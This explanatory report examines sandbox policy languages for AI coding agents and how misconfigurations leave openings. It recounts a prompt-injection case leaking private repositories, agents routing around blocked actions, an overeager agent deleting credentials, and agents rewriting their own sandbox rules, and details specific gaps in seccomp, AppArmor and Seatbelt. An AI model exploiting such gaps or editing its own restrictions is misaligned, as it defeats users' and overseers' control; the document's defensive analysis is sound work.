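# Sandbox Policy Languages and Misconfiguration Risk for AI Agents

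## What a sandbox policy is and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, in a loop. Coding agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run programs on their users' machines, often with nobody checking each step. A mistaken or manipulated agent can do damage, so developers put it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program and everything it starts can reach. The rules that set those limits are the sandbox's policy, and the notation for writing them is a policy language.

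Some policy languages are very powerful, and some are very hard to read. To find out whether these two properties lead policy writers to leave openings that an agent can use, we need to know what a policy is supposed to achieve and what counts as getting it wrong.

Most policies aim for least privilege. In Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's classic 1975 statement, quoted in *SkillScope* (2026), a program should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". People rarely achieve this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud services, in which accounts used 1% of the permissions they held. It also reports that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed.

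### The layers of an agent's sandbox

To open a file or a network connection, a program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each such request is a system call. A system call filter is a policy that allows some of these requests and refuses others. Linux filters system calls with seccomp. Ubuntu's *Privilege restriction*, a guide to that Linux distribution's security features, describes how containers and sandboxes use seccomp to limit untrusted software's contact with the kernel.

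Other policies control which files and resources a program may touch. Ordinary Unix file permissions let a file's owner share it, and any program running under the owner's account can do the same. Under mandatory access control (MAC), an administrator sets rules that programs and ordinary users cannot override. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) gives the Linux system SELinux as an example. AppArmor, which Ubuntu uses by default, is another.

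An agent's sandbox usually combines several mechanisms. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and the Claude Code documentation from Anthropic describe similar stacks:

- Process isolation gives the agent's commands a restricted view of the machine. Both products use a tool called bubblewrap for this on Linux, and Apple's built-in Seatbelt on macOS. Some users put the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine instead.
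- File rules say which folders commands may read and write. By default both products let commands write in the project folder and in temporary folders.
- A system call filter comes with Codex on Linux. In Claude Code it is an optional extra that blocks one kind of local connection between programs.
- Egress rules govern the traffic leaving the sandbox. Codex commands start with no network access. Claude Code sends connections through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each hostname against a list.
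- Command rules belong to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools. They settle which actions go ahead, which wait for the user's approval and which the harness refuses.

The harness checks a command's text before the command runs. The operating system restricts the process while it is running, so its limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", in Anthropic's words.

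These layers do not all restrict the same actions. Claude Code's operating-system sandbox applies only to shell commands. The harness's rules govern the agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, so a sandbox rule that stops commands from reading a file does not stop the built-in reading tool. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends sandboxing the whole process when the agent runs unattended. "The policy" is therefore several texts in several notations, and what the agent can access depends on all of them.

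### What the task needs and what the policy allows

Let N be the set of operations that a task needs, and let A be the set of operations that the policy allows. The ideal is A = N. A policy can miss it in two ways:

- Excess permission is A − N: what the policy allows and the task does not need.
- Missing permission is N − A: what the task needs and the policy forbids.

Suppose a task needs 10 operations, and the policy allows 25, including 9 of those 10. The excess is 25 − 9 = 16 operations and the shortfall is 10 − 9 = 1, so the policy is both too loose and too tight. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes *AuthBench*, a test in which frontier models infer the right permissions before a task begins. Language models that set permissions themselves in this way can withhold access that the task needs while granting access that it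 does not.

Real gaps between A and N can be much larger. Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs two read-only tools on that repository, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. An attacker reportedly exploited this kind of excess access by planting an instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

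*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an experimental way to find N. An agent runs with all the permissions that a project's instruction file requests, then runs again with one permission removed. If both results pass the same functional tests, the task did not need that permission. In the paper's running example, a developer asks the agent to rename a function, while the project's instructions also tell it to upload an archive to an outside machine. The upload requires permission to read the archive, run a transfer program and connect to the machine, none of which the renaming needs.

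Deleting a rule may change nothing, because a broader rule, perhaps one covering the whole folder, still allows the same access. This means A cannot be determined by reading a policy line by line, so Shi and colleagues have to compare the total access before and after each deletion.

N also depends on how the task is done. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) took 89 command-line tasks and imposed a strict policy based on common corporate restrictions. The benchmark's reference solution still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32 it failed, but the researchers could write a different solution that complied. For the remaining 7, no compliant solution existed. A task therefore has several possible Ns, one for each way of doing it, and a policy makes the task impossible only if it covers none of them.

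### Why the excess stays silent

In the earlier policy with 16 surplus operations and 1 missing one, the missing operation stops the work, and somebody complains. The surplus operations produce no error message, and the task finishes just as it would under a perfect policy. Shen observes that, in access control generally, a system that grants too much behaves normally and nobody notices until there is a breach. Capital One discovered a breach, which affected more than 100 million people, four months after the original misconfiguration.

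Suppose a command fails because the policy doesn't let it read one file. The policy's author could allow only that file, but allowing the whole folder is easier. If that adds 15 operations, only one of which the task needs, the policy will then allow 40. The shortfall drops from 1 to 0, but the excess rises from 16 to 30. Work resumes after either repair, so the author gets no signal that allowing the folder was worse.

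There is good evidence that people take the easy repair. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traced many misconfigurations to trial and error, which it attributed to systems giving administrators too little information about why a request was refused. According to Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, 38.1% of the cases in that research introduced a security misconfiguration. In their own experiment, 20 people worked on five real access problems, and 44.0% of the repairs made without the researchers' diagnostic tool were insecure. Nine of the 20 were graduate students, and the problems did not involve agent sandboxes, so the exact percentage may not carry over, but the incentive to take the easy repair does. In one case that Shen and colleagues cite, the most popular answer on a help forum was to switch off the web server's access control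 altogether.

Agents add to the pressure to loosen a policy. When Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 agents under their strict policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. The extra failures were mostly runs that hit the time limit or ended in a wrong solution, so an owner may see a higher bill rather than a clear error about a missing permission. Where the harness asks users for approval instead, they may grant it almost every time. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that its users approved 93% of requests.

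A sandbox policy can be an allowlist, which permits only what it names, or a denylist, which permits everything except what it names. Forgetting an entry on a denylist creates an excess permission that may remain for years, whereas someone will soon discover a permission missing from an allowlist. Claude Code's protection for passwords and keys works as a denylist. Anthropic supplies no built-in list, so it restricts only the credentials that the user remembers to name.

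### Policies that nothing enforces

A policy can match the task exactly and still fail if nothing enforces it. Ubuntu lists SELinux's three modes as enforcing, permissive and disabled. In permissive mode, SELinux logs violations but blocks nothing. Smack, a simpler MAC system, can run with its rules in force and still never refuse access. Unless an administrator assigns labels, every process and file carries the same default label, and the rules allow access between matching labels.

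Agent products have similar problems. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but the machine lacks a required component, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to exit instead. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which wraps the whole agent, starts even without the user's settings file and applies its own strict defaults, so Anthropic warns users not to treat a clean start as proof that their settings loaded.

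In these cases, we can learn little from A as written about what the agent can reach. An unenforced policy is also as hard to notice as an excess permission, because the only sign is that nothing is ever refused, which is also true of a perfect policy. The remedy is to test whether the policy is enforced. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues sent probes to confirm that every restriction was active, and their system would not start if any check failed.

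### Expressiveness, obscurity and intent

Expressiveness is the range of distinctions between permitted and forbidden actions that a policy language can state. Obscurity is how hard it is to tell from a policy's text what it will permit. More expressive languages often produce more obscure policies. Ubuntu describes AppArmor, whose rules name file paths, as generally simpler to configure, and SELinux, whose rules refer to labels on every object, as finer-grained but significantly more complex. Shen reports the same tradeoff in XACML, a general-purpose language for access policies. Its logical operators, pattern matching and procedures for settling conflicts between rules make it flexible, but they also make correct policies harder to write and real-world policies harder to verify.

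A policy language can be obscure without being very expressive. Claude Code's file rules are a small language, yet a path that begins with a single slash starts from the root of the disk in a sandbox rule and from the project folder in a harness rule.

Low expressiveness is not safe in itself either, because an author whose policy language cannot express N has to choose a larger A. The user of the GitHub token discussed above, for example, could not restrict it to reading one repository because that type of token does not support such a restriction. GitHub also offers a finer-grained token, and Parkinson and colleagues note that one restricted to reading that repository would have prevented the attack. An expressive language lets an author keep the excess small, but it may also make a large excess hard to see. Which effect is bigger in practice is an empirical question.

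The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates security configuration issues from software flaws in *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, and has a separate scoring system for configuration issues. This distinction affects what should count as an error. A flaw is a mistake in the enforcing software, and policy authors cannot work around every one. A misconfiguration is a difference between what the policy's owner meant to permit and what the policy permits when the software works as designed. Agents have both problems. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that the open-source agent OpenClaw has over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They tested it alongside three similar agents and found that several protections failed, and that running the agents securely took detailed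 knowledge and careful configuration.

A deliberately permissive policy is not a misconfiguration, even when its excess is enormous, because the owner gets what they asked for. Codex, for example, has a setting that removes both the sandbox and the approval requests, and OpenAI put the word "dangerously" in its name. Defaults are harder to classify. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer by default, including files that hold credentials. Keeping that default is a choice if the owner knows about it and a misconfiguration if they don't, though the policy may be identical in both cases. A study that examines only policy files can therefore measure excess, but not how much of it owners intended.

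### When the confined program is an agent

Much of the practice of writing policies developed around fixed programs, such as web servers. A web server needs roughly the same operations from month to month, so a policy author can watch it and gradually correct the policy to bring A closer to N.

An agent's needs change with every task. A single standing policy that supports tasks 1 to k has to allow the union of N₁, N₂, …, Nₖ. Suppose each of ten tasks needs 10 operations, 4 shared by all the tasks and 6 unique to that task. The union contains 4 + 10 × 6 = 64 operations, so even a flawless standing policy allows 54 operations that the current task doesn't need. In an example from *SkillScope*, collecting details of the user's machine and sending them in a report is legitimate when the user asked for that report, and excessive when the user asked for something else.

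The obvious response is to write a new policy for each task, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends permissions that follow the current task and adjust as it evolves. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that organisations settled for giving people permissions by job role because nobody could issue an employee with new permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software could compute the permissions when the work is assigned. But the text may not show every permission the agent will need. Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent can discover new subgoals during the task, and that an estimate of what it will need can be too narrow or too broad.

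An agent may also search for openings. A fixed program generally leaves its surplus permissions unused unless it has a bug or an attacker takes control of it. An agent chooses its own actions, and Davidovich and colleagues observed that when a policy blocks one action, some agents retry, some give up and some find another route. Looking for another route lets an agent complete a task whose standard solution the policy forbids, but it could also lead the agent to a permission that the policy's author left by mistake. This requires no hostile intent. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a request to tidy a folder of five files, where a cautious agent deletes two junk files and an overeager one also deletes the only copy of the production credentials. Pirch and colleagues accordingly treat the model like a human user in operating system security, as an untrusted party whose every action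 needs checking.

Finally, an agent that can edit files may be able to edit the files that hold its own rules. To prevent this, Codex makes its configuration folder read-only, even inside a project where the agent may otherwise write. Claude Code denies sandboxed commands write access to its settings files because, as Anthropic explains, a command that could edit them could grant itself permissions. Anthropic tells users of its separate sandbox runtime to block writes to further configuration paths themselves, since a session that can write there could leave behind rules that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the agent starts.

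This limits what we can learn from counting surplus operations. If A includes permission to rewrite the policy, the agent can change A to whatever it chooses. Of the 16 surplus operations in the example, 15 might be harmless, but permission to rewrite the policy would matter more than all of them combined.

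## How seccomp, SELinux, AppArmor and Seatbelt express a rule

How closely a sandbox policy can fit a task depends partly on what its language can express. For example, a policy might need to let an agent read one project folder, append to one log file and connect to one host, and block everything else. Seccomp, SELinux and AppArmor on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS differ in how much of this they can express.

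| | Read one folder | Append to one log | Connect to one host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp | No | No | No |
| SELinux | Yes, if the files carry the right labels | Yes, on the same condition | Only with packet labels assigned elsewhere |
| AppArmor | Yes, by path | Yes, by path | By numeric address, on some kernels |
| Seatbelt | Yes, by path | Can limit writing to the log, but not to appending | Doubtful, except for the machine itself |

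The last column is the weakest. A program connecting to a host by name usually looks the name up first and then gives the kernel a numeric address, so the kernel has only the address to check. One name can map to many addresses, and they change. Claude Code's proxy avoids this problem by checking hostnames.

### Seccomp

When a program under a seccomp filter makes a system call, the kernel runs the filter before it does anything else. The filter is a small program written in BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), an instruction set first designed for filtering network traffic. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, the filter receives the system call's number, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and up to six arguments. It returns an action for the kernel to take, such as allowing the call, refusing it with an error or killing the process.

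This fragment allows openat, the usual call for opening a file:

```
/* load the number of the system call */
BPF_STMT(BPF_LD | BPF_W | BPF_ABS, offsetof(struct seccomp_data, nr)),
/* if it is 257 (openat), go on; otherwise skip one line */
BPF_JUMP(BPF_JMP | BPF_JEQ | BPF_K, 257, 0, 1),
/* allow the call */
BPF_STMT(BPF_RET | BPF_K, SECCOMP_RET_ALLOW),
```

The seccomp fragment does not restrict which files the agent can open. The developer cannot limit access to the project folder because openat takes the file name as a pointer, the memory address where the name is stored, and a seccomp filter cannot follow pointers. A filter cannot restrict the call for connecting to a host by destination either, because that call also takes its destination as a pointer.

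The kernel's developers chose this limit deliberately. If a filter could read the name from memory, another part of the program could change the name after the check but before the kernel used it. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the kernel's guide, explains that this attack is prevented because filters can't follow pointers.

A seccomp filter can check arguments that are plain numbers. For example, it can check whether a program is opening a file for reading or for appending, but it would apply that check to every file. The tutorial *Seccomp-BPF* shows a filter that allows writing only to a program's two standard outputs, which have fixed numbers. Similarly, the developer could try opening the log in advance and allowing writes only to its number. But that number may later refer to a different file unless the filter also controls the calls that reassign it.

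Products therefore combine seccomp with something else, and the kernel's guide states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." In Chrome, according to the tutorial cited above, the processes that render web pages cannot open files themselves and must request them through the main browser process. The coding tool Cursor uses seccomp to block unsafe calls and Landlock, another Linux mechanism, to restrict files. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that finding and remounting the files a user wants hidden is the slowest part of Cursor's Linux sandbox. They would have preferred to check each path as the agent used it, as they can on macOS.

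Since Linux 5.0, a filter can also pass a call to a supervising program, which can read the file name from the agent's memory. That brings back the timing problem, so the guide tells developers to copy the arguments before making a decision. Using a supervisor also moves the real policy into the supervisor's code, where someone reading only the filter will not find it.

A seccomp filter is easy to misread even when it can express the intended rule. The number 257 means openat only for 64-bit calls on 64-bit x86 processors. The same machine may also accept 32-bit calls, which have different numbers, and the kernel's guide describes failing to check the architecture as the biggest pitfall in using seccomp. The fragment above has no such check, and a reader would have to know that it should be there to notice that it is missing.

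Checking the architecture may not be enough either. According to the Linux man-pages, 64-bit x86 has a second calling convention that uses the same architecture code but sets one different bit in the system call number. A denylist that omits the second set of numbers won't block calls made that way. The manual strongly recommends allowlists, partly for this reason and partly because a denylist needs a new entry whenever Linux adds a dangerous system call.

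Most programs make system calls through the C library, so a programmer who writes "open" gets whichever call the library uses for opening files. In version 2.26, the GNU C library switched from the open call to openat on all architectures. After that update, an unchanged denylist containing only open would stop blocking most file access, while an unchanged allowlist containing only open would break the program. Some requests for the time never reach the kernel, so filtering system calls has no effect on them.

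The kernel ignores the upper half of some numeric arguments, but a seccomp filter receives the whole number. The filter can therefore fail to match a value that the kernel treats as equal to the one in the rule.

A process can have several seccomp filters. The kernel runs them all and applies the strictest action they return, so adding a filter can never loosen the policy. Child processes inherit their parent's filters and keep them when they start a different program. The "log" action records a call and then lets it proceed, so a filter that returns it for every call blocks nothing.

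### SELinux

In SELinux, every process and every file carries a label, and rules connect labels. The requirement might look like this, leaving out some routine permissions for setting up a connection:

```
allow agent_t project_t:dir    { open read search getattr };
allow agent_t project_t:file   { open read getattr };
allow agent_t agent_log_t:file { open append getattr };
allow agent_t build_host_t:packet { send recv };
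```

A process labelled `agent_t` may read folders and files labelled `project_t`. It may also append to files labelled `agent_log_t`. This part matches the requirement exactly because SELinux treats appending and writing as separate permissions. The last line does not specify a host, so a separate firewall rule has to put the label `build_host_t` on traffic to and from the right machine.

The folder doesn't appear in the text either. Linux stores labels with the files, and a separate list records which paths should get which labels. If an administrator gave the label `project_t` to a whole home directory, the agent could read all of it under the same four lines. A file that someone moves into the project folder normally keeps its old label, whereas a copy normally takes the folder's label, so the agent may be able to read only one of two files in the same folder.

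Labels stay with a file when its name changes, and analysts can work out which labels may interact without running the system. The AppArmor project, which maintains the main alternative, credits SELinux with this advantage in its comparison of the two, but argues that SELinux makes the policy's author responsible for the interactions of many thousands of system-wide rules. Allow rules add up, so any other module can grant `agent_t` more access than a short module like the one above does.

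The reader also has to know which label the agent will run under. *A Comparative Analysis of Linux Mandatory Access Control Policy Enforcement Mechanisms* (Brimhall, Garrard and colleagues, 2023) describes how SELinux determines this. SELinux maps each user to a role, each role may use certain process labels (called domains), and rules match those domains against the labels on files and other objects. A child process usually keeps its parent's label, but when it starts a particular program, a transition rule can assign a different label, which may carry more permissions.

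Default settings can also leave an agent unconfined. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux, according to AppArmor's developers, SELinux maps all users, including administrators, to a user called `unconfined_u`. An agent started from a terminal may then run with an unconfined label, and the four lines about `agent_t` will not apply to it. Docker on Red Hat systems also leaves its SELinux confinement off unless an administrator turns it on. AppArmor's developers have an interest in mentioning these defaults, but an administrator can check both on a real machine.

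Some SELinux protections also depend on Booleans, on-off settings that an administrator can change. The `deny_ptrace` Boolean, for example, controls whether processes may use the debugging call that lets one process inspect and control another. To know whether that call is permitted, a reader needs to check the Boolean's current setting as well as the allow rules.

### AppArmor

AppArmor attaches a profile to a program and lists what the program may do:

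```
profile agent /usr/local/bin/agent {
  /home/ana/project/    r,
  /home/ana/project/**  r,
  /home/ana/agent.log   a,
  network inet stream,
}
```

The `r` means read, the `a` means append, and the two asterisks cover everything below the folder. This is much easier to follow than the other two. AppArmor's developers say they wanted rules to match the application's own view of the system and the kernel to translate them.

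But the network line is a trap. It allows ordinary internet connections to every host, not just the one in the requirement. Newer versions of AppArmor have rules that can name a numeric address, and whether those rules work depends on the kernel:

- Debian's *apparmor.d*, the manual for AppArmor 4.1.7, lists network rules among the features that Debian does not yet support.
- *add fine grained network mediation support*, the proposal that added the detailed rules to AppArmor's tools, left out address ranges, port ranges and subnets for the time being.
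- In August 2025 a developer wrote in the mailing-list thread *Upstream kernel socket path isolation* that address-level control was still unfinished in the standard Linux kernel. Johansen (2026), in *History log of /linux/security/apparmor/af_inet.c*, was still "preparing for" it in June 2026.
- Ubuntu's kernels have their own version of this code. Garcia (2026), in *fix network mediation issues*, reported that part of it had dropped out of one Ubuntu kernel during a routine update, which broke network control for profiles using the newer rules.

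On a kernel without the necessary support, an AppArmor profile that names one address can load and still allow connections to every address, and nothing in the profile's text shows this. In an August 2025 thread, a user was surprised by how differently the standard kernel handled AppArmor and had found no mention of the difference in any distribution's documentation.

File rules have fewer surprises, but they do combine. The AppArmor manual says that the order of rules within a block does not matter and that a policy is conventionally split across several files. In the mailing-list thread *deny and selectively allow in AppArmor?*, developers add that permissions accumulate where rules overlap. If one rule lets a program read everything and another lets it write one file, the program can both read and write that file. So if the agent's profile included a shared file with a rule allowing writes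 anywhere in Ana's home directory, the agent could overwrite the log, even though the profile would still contain the append-only rule and a reader might assume the log was protected.

A deny rule normally overrides any allow rule, wherever it appears, so it reliably protects a file from an overly broad shared rule. This also prevents an author from denying a whole folder and then allowing one file inside it with an ordinary rule.

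Child processes are the most important complication for coding agents, which spend much of their time starting other programs. The profile above doesn't permit executing anything, so a working version would need more lines. Each of these lines has a short code that determines whether the new program keeps the agent's profile, moves to another profile (as in SUSE's annotated example) or runs unconfined. The codes for keeping the profile and running unconfined differ by one letter.

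The profile also applies only to the program at the path in its first line. If a user installs the agent in another folder, it runs without a profile unless something else confines it. AppArmor also covers less of the kernel than SELinux. By its developers' count, AppArmor uses 80 of the checkpoints that Linux 6.19 offers to security modules, while SELinux uses 217, though they argue that AppArmor's rules are finer in some situations.

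### Seatbelt

Like Claude Code and Codex, Cursor relies on Seatbelt on macOS. Betts and colleagues explain that Cursor's engineers first considered Apple's App Sandbox, containers and virtual machines. The App Sandbox would have required them to sign every program an agent might run, containers would have limited agents to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. They chose Seatbelt even though in 2016 Apple had deprecated the tool for applying it.

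A Seatbelt profile for the requirement might begin like this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/project"))
(allow file-write-data (literal "/Users/ana/agent.log"))
```

The second line denies everything that no later rule allows. `subpath` covers a folder and all its contents, and `literal` matches a single path. The last line lets the agent change the log's contents but not delete the file. This is still looser than the requirement, because the agent can overwrite earlier entries. North Pole Security's *Sandbox Rules*, a detailed guide from a company that sells Mac management software, lists separate permissions for creating, deleting and modifying files, but none for appending.

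Apple does not document this language for outside developers. In the forum thread *implement entitlement "com.apple.security.files.user-selected.read-only" in sandbox profile*, a developer asked how to write a particular rule, and Quinn, an Apple support engineer, replied that the language "is not documented for third-party use". This has been much the same for over a decade. Blazakis (2011), in *The Apple Sandbox*, found that Apple's manual pages listed five ready-made profiles but did not explain how to write a new one. Apple's profile files carried a warning that the rules were a private interface that could change at any time without notice.

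Many examples and unofficial explanations of Seatbelt profiles are public. Apple publishes a real profile with the source code of WebKit, Safari's browser engine. Blazakis worked out much of the system by reverse engineering it. Two engineers on Google's Chromium browser, who sign as kerrnel and rsesek, wrote a short guide for their colleagues in 2020 because no official one existed. *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024) goes further and counts around 90 kinds of filter in macOS 15. A determined profile author can learn a great deal from these sources, but most of the information comes from people who inferred the rules from Apple's software.

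Guides to Seatbelt do not always agree. The sample policy in *Sandboxing on macOS* writes the default rule as "default deny", while the other guides and Apple's own profiles use "deny default". More seriously, North Pole Security says that the last matching rule wins when two conflict, but Blazakis quotes a comment in Apple's code that the first match decides. Both can be right, because the comment describes the table that Seatbelt builds from a profile, and the builder may put later rules first. But anyone who applied the comment to the profile's text would get the order of precedence backwards.

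Rule order matters in Seatbelt because the last matching rule wins. Agent Safehouse, a tool that generates Seatbelt policies for agents, ends every policy with deny rules that stop the agent from editing the tool's own configuration file. These rules work because they come last, and Apple has not promised outside developers that the last match will keep winning.

It is also unclear whether a Seatbelt rule can allow connections to a single outside host. North Pole Security's guide gives a host name with a port as a valid destination, but at least some versions of macOS reject this and accept only the local machine or a wildcard. A policy author who needs one outside host can allow connections to a proxy on the same machine and put the host rule in the proxy, which then becomes part of the policy.

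Other mistakes are possible even with a good guide. Consider this rule:

```
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/project") (vnode-type REGULAR-FILE))
```

When a Seatbelt rule lists several filters, it applies if any one of them matches, according to North Pole Security. Suppose a rule allows writes and has two filters, one for the project folder and one for regular files. It lets the agent write anything in the folder and any regular file elsewhere on the disk, subject to the system's other protections, although it looks as if it covers only regular files in the folder. To require both conditions, the author has to wrap the filters in `require-all`, and neither version produces an error.

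A profile's effect can also depend on information outside it. Seatbelt's language is a dialect of Scheme, with conditions, loops and macros, and a profile can take parameters at startup. In an example from Chromium's guide, a rule applies to the user's home directory, and the program supplies the directory's location. Cursor generates its whole policy at run time from project settings, administrator settings and a file listing what the agent should ignore, so the policy text may differ between developers' machines.

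In Seatbelt, child processes inherit the sandbox, and *Sandboxing on macOS* reports that a process cannot remove it once it is in place. However, a policy can accept what Apple calls extensions, which are tokens from another process that grant access to more files later. A reader who finds an extension rule therefore needs to know which processes issue the tokens. macOS also checks its own system-wide policy first, which can deny something that the profile allows.

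New versions of macOS can also cause sandbox failures. In 2026 a user reported in the forum thread *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)* that sandboxed commands in Cursor were failing with no output. The default macOS shell, zsh, had begun reading several system values at startup, which a minimal Seatbelt profile did not allow. Cursor's staff confirmed the problem with the minimal profile but could not reproduce it with Cursor's own, which allowed more. They suggested turning off the sandbox as a workaround, and the user later found that the problem had gone away.

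The Chromium engineers weighed the same tradeoff deliberately. A more permissive profile is less likely to break when Apple changes what its software needs, but more likely to help an attacker. Chromium's processes originally collected the resources they needed before entering the sandbox, because nobody knew how to find out what those resources were. The engineers replaced this with explicit lists, accepting more breakage in exchange for a policy they could audit after every macOS release.

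### Whether more expressive means harder

The worked rule suggests that a less expressive language can be harder to read. Seccomp can express none of the requirement's three parts, yet its fragment is the hardest of the four to read, while AppArmor handles both file rules in three plain lines. The comparisons of SELinux with AppArmor in the previous section better fit the natural assumption that a more expressive language is harder to use.

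Brimhall and colleagues compared SELinux with policies written in a newer form of BPF, which administrators can attach to the same kernel checkpoints that SELinux uses. They concluded that the BPF policies were more expressive than SELinux's and easier to implement. Seccomp filters are also BPF programs, but they run as a system call enters the kernel and receive only numbers. The newer programs run later and can examine the kernel's record of the file or process involved.

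The timing tests, run on one small cloud machine, covered policies for three tasks: blocking network connections, blocking setuid programs (which run with their owner's privileges, like the one for changing a password), and blocking the debugging call. BPF was faster in every comparison when requests came back to back, and the results were mixed when requests came ten seconds apart. The differences were all under a ten-thousandth of a second, and speed doesn't affect whether people write correct policies.

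The finding that BPF was easier rests mainly on the second task. The BPF policy could check whether a program had the relevant marking and refuse to run it for listed users. SELinux had no equivalent, so its version approximated the rule by giving the user a role that could not take on administrator privileges. It is quite believable that the BPF version was easier, because a more expressive language spares the author the difficulty of finding a workaround.

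This is limited evidence, though. "Easier" was the researchers' own judgement, and they tested no other policy authors. They also started with someone else's BPF programs and tried to reproduce them in SELinux, which favours BPF because every task was one it could already do. Tasks drawn from existing SELinux policies might have given a different result. For the debugging call, SELinux needed only the `deny_ptrace` switch, while BPF needed a program at each of two checkpoints.

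The paired policies also differed in what they blocked. In the network task, the SELinux policy barred a category of user from all network sockets, while the BPF policy refused connections to addresses on a denylist. The relative ease of writing the two policies is therefore weak evidence of the effort needed to reach equal protection.

In the paper's discussion, which is more cautious than its headline, Brimhall and colleagues acknowledge that writing these BPF policies takes proficiency in kernel programming, that SELinux has better administrative tools, and that its policies may be easier to create and manage in some cases. The more expressive language may well be easier for a kernel programmer with an unusual rule in mind, but most people who configure a coding agent are not kernel programmers.

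Brimhall and colleagues considered writing a rule, which is a different task from finding out what a finished policy permits. SELinux's fixed form of rule helps with the second task, because software can search the rules for everything that a given label may do. A BPF policy can contain almost any logic that its author can write as code, so someone has to understand that code to learn what the policy permits.

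## How developers write system call filters by hand

Few programmers ever write a seccomp filter. People who use a coding agent usually get one from the product's developers, who may have copied it from another project. *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems* (Alhindi and Hallett, 2024) reports filters in the source code of 406 of Debian's 59,893 packages and 396 of Fedora's 63,706. That is less than 1% in each case, although many more packages depend on one that has a filter.

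Alhindi and Hallett (2025), from the University of Bristol, then watched seven developers with seccomp experience write filters for *Playing in the Sandbox*, giving them an hour to confine a 115-line C program. Alhindi (2024) had advertised the study on an open-source security mailing list, in a post titled *Looking for developers who know how to use Seccomp*, and offered a £200 voucher. The participants therefore probably knew more about the subject than most programmers.

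### The filters they wrote

Six of the seven participants produced a working filter, and no two filters matched. The filters contained between 9 and 27 system calls, and only one participant checked any arguments. For comparison, *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) counts 361 calls that Docker's default filter allows outright. Docker's filter has to suit almost anything a user might run in a container.

The participants' filters can differ and still be correct, because a filter applies only from the moment the program loads it. A developer who loads the filter after the program has opened its files doesn't need to allow the call for opening files, while one who loads it at the start of the program does.

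Some of the filters did contain errors, though. This short filter, adapted from an example in Alhindi and Hallett's survey, shows where they can arise:

```
/* 1: kill the program if it makes a call not listed below */
filter = seccomp_init(SCMP_ACT_KILL_PROCESS);
/* 2: allow reading */
seccomp_rule_add(filter, SCMP_ACT_ALLOW, SCMP_SYS(read), 0);
/* 3: allow writing, but only to standard output (number 1) */
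seccomp_rule_add(filter, SCMP_ACT_ALLOW, SCMP_SYS(write),
                 1 /* one condition */, SCMP_A0(SCMP_CMP_EQ, 1));
/* 4: allow the program to exit */
seccomp_rule_add(filter, SCMP_ACT_ALLOW, SCMP_SYS(exit_group), 0);
/* 5: start enforcing */
seccomp_load(filter);
```

It uses libseccomp, a library that generates the BPF code, so the author can write the names of calls instead of their numbers.

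Two participants allowed about 15 calls that the program did not need, including the call for starting other programs. Like rule 2 in the example, the rules allowing these calls would never produce an error message. Two participants forgot the exit path, which is like leaving out rule 4. The seventh participant, who worked with raw BPF code, did not finish.

Developers can easily forget to allow the exit system call because it doesn't appear in their own code. A C program normally ends by returning from its main function, and the C library then makes the call. Unlike most missing permissions, this one may not stop the program from finishing its work. The program may already have printed the correct output, so the developer can miss the fault.

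One person made both mistakes, so at least three of the six working filters had neither. These counts are a poor basis for error rates. Two people out of seven is 29%, but even if the seven were a random sample of seccomp developers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 71%. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A 115-line program has fewer hidden calls than real software, which should make the task easier, but real projects allow more than an hour and usually have tests.

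The study also doesn't show how good the filters in real software are, because none of the seven developers was working on a production application. We therefore can't use it to check the statement in *SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) that most production applications start with an overly permissive filter and rarely change it.

No one tried to exploit the participants' filters either, so we don't know how much the extra calls would help an attacker. A program started by a filtered program inherits the filter and can make only the calls on the same list. So the harm from permission to start other programs, which sounds like the worst of the extra calls, would depend on what else the developer had allowed.

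### Why the lists came out wrong

A developer can record the calls a program makes by running it under a tracing tool such as strace. In the study, trusting these traces was one reason filters allowed more calls than the programs needed. A trace begins with the call that launches the program, then the calls that load its libraries. The program makes these calls before its filter takes effect and may never make some of them again. A developer who copies the whole list into the filter therefore allows the program to start other programs, even if it never does so.

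A trace can also miss calls that the program will need later. *I'm giving up on seccomp* (Murray, 2020) describes this problem in NTPsec, software that keeps computers' clocks accurate. To collect a full list of calls, a developer has to trigger every uncommon path during the trace, such as switching to a new log file or reloading a renewed certificate. Murray had a list of these paths but didn't know whether it was complete, and decided that the exercise was too much trouble to be practical.

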